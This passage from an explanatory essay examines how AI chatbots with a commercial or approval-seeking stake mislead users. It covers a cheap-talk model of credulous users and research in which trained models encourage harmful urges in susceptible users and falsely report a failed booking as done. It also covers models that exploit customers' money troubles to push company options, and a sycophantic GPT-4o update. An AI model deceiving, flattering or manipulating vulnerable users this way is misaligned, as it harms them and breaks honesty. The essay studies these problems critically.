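The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. But choosing a sponsored book did not necessarily harm the reader, because the sponsored books were selected at random and were no worse than the others on average. When the researchers offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep it. The share who kept a sponsored book was about 5 percentage points lower after people learned which books were sponsored. A stronger test of credulity would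 have the chatbot promote products that were clearly worse for the buyer.

Warnings may work better when they appear next to the text they refer to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. People who used it moved 3.3 points towards the view the AI was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

Users can also change what the system tells them. Earlier research found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price if the operator nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four short requests that users could add to their prompts. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. These requests only help users who already suspect that the system has a stake in what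 it recommends.

### When the system can tell users apart

The analyst publishes one report for all investors, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. It may remember earlier conversations, and even one message can reveal how much someone knows. If a system can identify credulous users, it no longer has to write for a mixed audience.

This illustration is a new calculation from Ottaviani and Squintani's model, using the earlier scale from 0 to 10 and a bias b of 0.5. It does not describe any real system. If the system addresses a credulous user alone, she hears x + b, or x + 0.5. In a mixed audience with α = 0.2, she would hear x + b/α, or x + 2.5, except near the top of the scale.

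When the system can tell users apart, the strategic user no longer gets the precise information she had in a mixed audience. As in cheap talk, she learns only which of three intervals contains x. The average loss is then 0.24 for a credulous user and 1.59 for a strategic one, whatever the value of α. The table compares these losses with the average losses in a mixed audience.

| Credulous share α | Credulous user, mixed audience | Strategic user, mixed audience | All users, mixed audience | All users, told apart | System, mixed audience | System, told apart |
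|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 2.47 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.19 | 0.56 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 5.21 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 16.7 | 0.42 | 2.04 | 1.46 | 1.92 | 1.66 |

When at least a fifth of users are credulous, both the system and users as a whole do worse if the system can tell which users are credulous. However, the system cannot credibly promise to ignore what it knows about each user. When only a tenth are credulous, both do better if the system can identify them, because it would otherwise tell those few users very large lies.

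Teaching some users to be sceptical no longer harms the others, as it could in a mixed audience, because a credulous user hears x + 0.5 however many others there are. A strategic user could also pretend to be credulous, hear x + 0.5, subtract 0.5 and learn x almost exactly. If many people did this, the system would again face a mixed audience and start to exaggerate more.

The credulous user gains from being alone only because the system's goal is to mislead her by a limited amount. If its goal is always a higher rating, other users may protect her by objecting to bad answers. Suppose 2 out of 100 users would give a harmful reply a thumbs-up and the other 98 would give it a thumbs-down. Training on these ratings would discourage sending the reply to all 100, but a system that could send it only to those two would avoid the bad ratings.

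### Training that singles out a susceptible minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce this behaviour. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on good and bad ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most users rewarded responsible advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. These few, whom the researchers called "gameable", had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

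Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as their share fell. It did not depend on describing those users as gullible, since the model could learn from other cues.

These users were susceptible in a broader sense than credulous investors, because they wanted encouragement and did not need to believe a false claim. In a second setting, which is closer to credulity, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking failed with an error the user could not see. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. All users in this setting were gameable, so the result does not show that the chatbot singled out credulous people.

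Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of it, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

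Standard tests also missed the problem. After training with 2 percent gameable users, the therapy model scored about the same on tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before. Adding safety examples improved models' scores, but those models still gave harmful advice.

The simulation shows that training can teach a model to target susceptible users when they leave clues about themselves, but it does not show how common such users are. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta later trained a much larger model partly on real users' heart reactions. In live tests, the version trained most strongly on these reactions received 28 percent more hearts, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Training too hard for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers did not report whether the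 model treated susceptible users differently.

### Using a customer's troubles against her

Models can also target people without having had this kind of training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then instructed it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model always recommended the refund. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take it.

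Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. In the nine open-source models, mentioning money troubles made this tactic 10.4 percentage points more common than saying that money was not an issue, after allowing for how often it appeared without a sales goal. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points.

When customers said they didn't understand the product, the open-source models exploited this 3.4 points less often than they exploited other customers' claims to understand it. The models did not single out the customers who seemed easiest to fool, and they seem to have targeted people's worries more than their credulity.

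Not all the models targeted customers, either. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not what customers would have chosen. But Jiang and colleagues cite work by Sabour and colleagues in which an adviser with a hidden aim raised the odds of people choosing a worse option five- to eightfold, though people still rated the adviser as helpful.

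### Does experience make users more sceptical?

Few studies follow the same users long enough to answer this question, and most measure reliance immediately after people see an answer, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out. These are some of the longer ones:

| Study | People and duration | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), *Tailored to you* | 992 people, five days | Reliance on relationship advice and feelings about the AI |
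| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) | 1,400 people, three weeks | Mainly social effects of flattering AI |
| *Living with AI Companions* (2026) | 439 people, about a year | Well-being |

Akbulut and colleagues found that people's views of how competent and useful the AI was changed mainly through repeated use, not because its answers were personalized. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that their trust came to depend more on the issue, such as reliability or data safety. None of these studies tested whether users learn to discount claims from a system with a stake.

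Jones and colleagues' results suggest that users will learn faster where they can quickly check the answers, as a programmer can by running code. But visible mistakes do not always destroy trust. In one field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system even though they recognized its flaws.

As in the analyst's market, newcomers can keep the share of credulous receivers high. Experienced users may also have to relearn how much to discount a model's claims when the model changes. Jones and colleagues could not use GPT-4.5 in their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A user who had learned how much that model exaggerated could not assume that its replacement would exaggerate by the same amount.

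Reputation and competition between providers should reward honesty when users can recognize it. Otherwise, they may reward answers that users like. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, and flattery made users trust a model more. Han and colleagues found that a 10-point rise in the share of heart reactions was associated with 8 percent higher odds that a new user was still active in the second week. A provider that competes for users might therefore be tempted to train for approval.

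OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows how approval can hide a problem. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. In training the update, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse.

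Competition may do even less for customers of a company that uses someone else's model. An airline, for example, chooses the model behind its assistant and writes the instructions. A passenger with a cancelled flight cannot see those instructions or switch to another model, and she may never find out that she could have had a refund.
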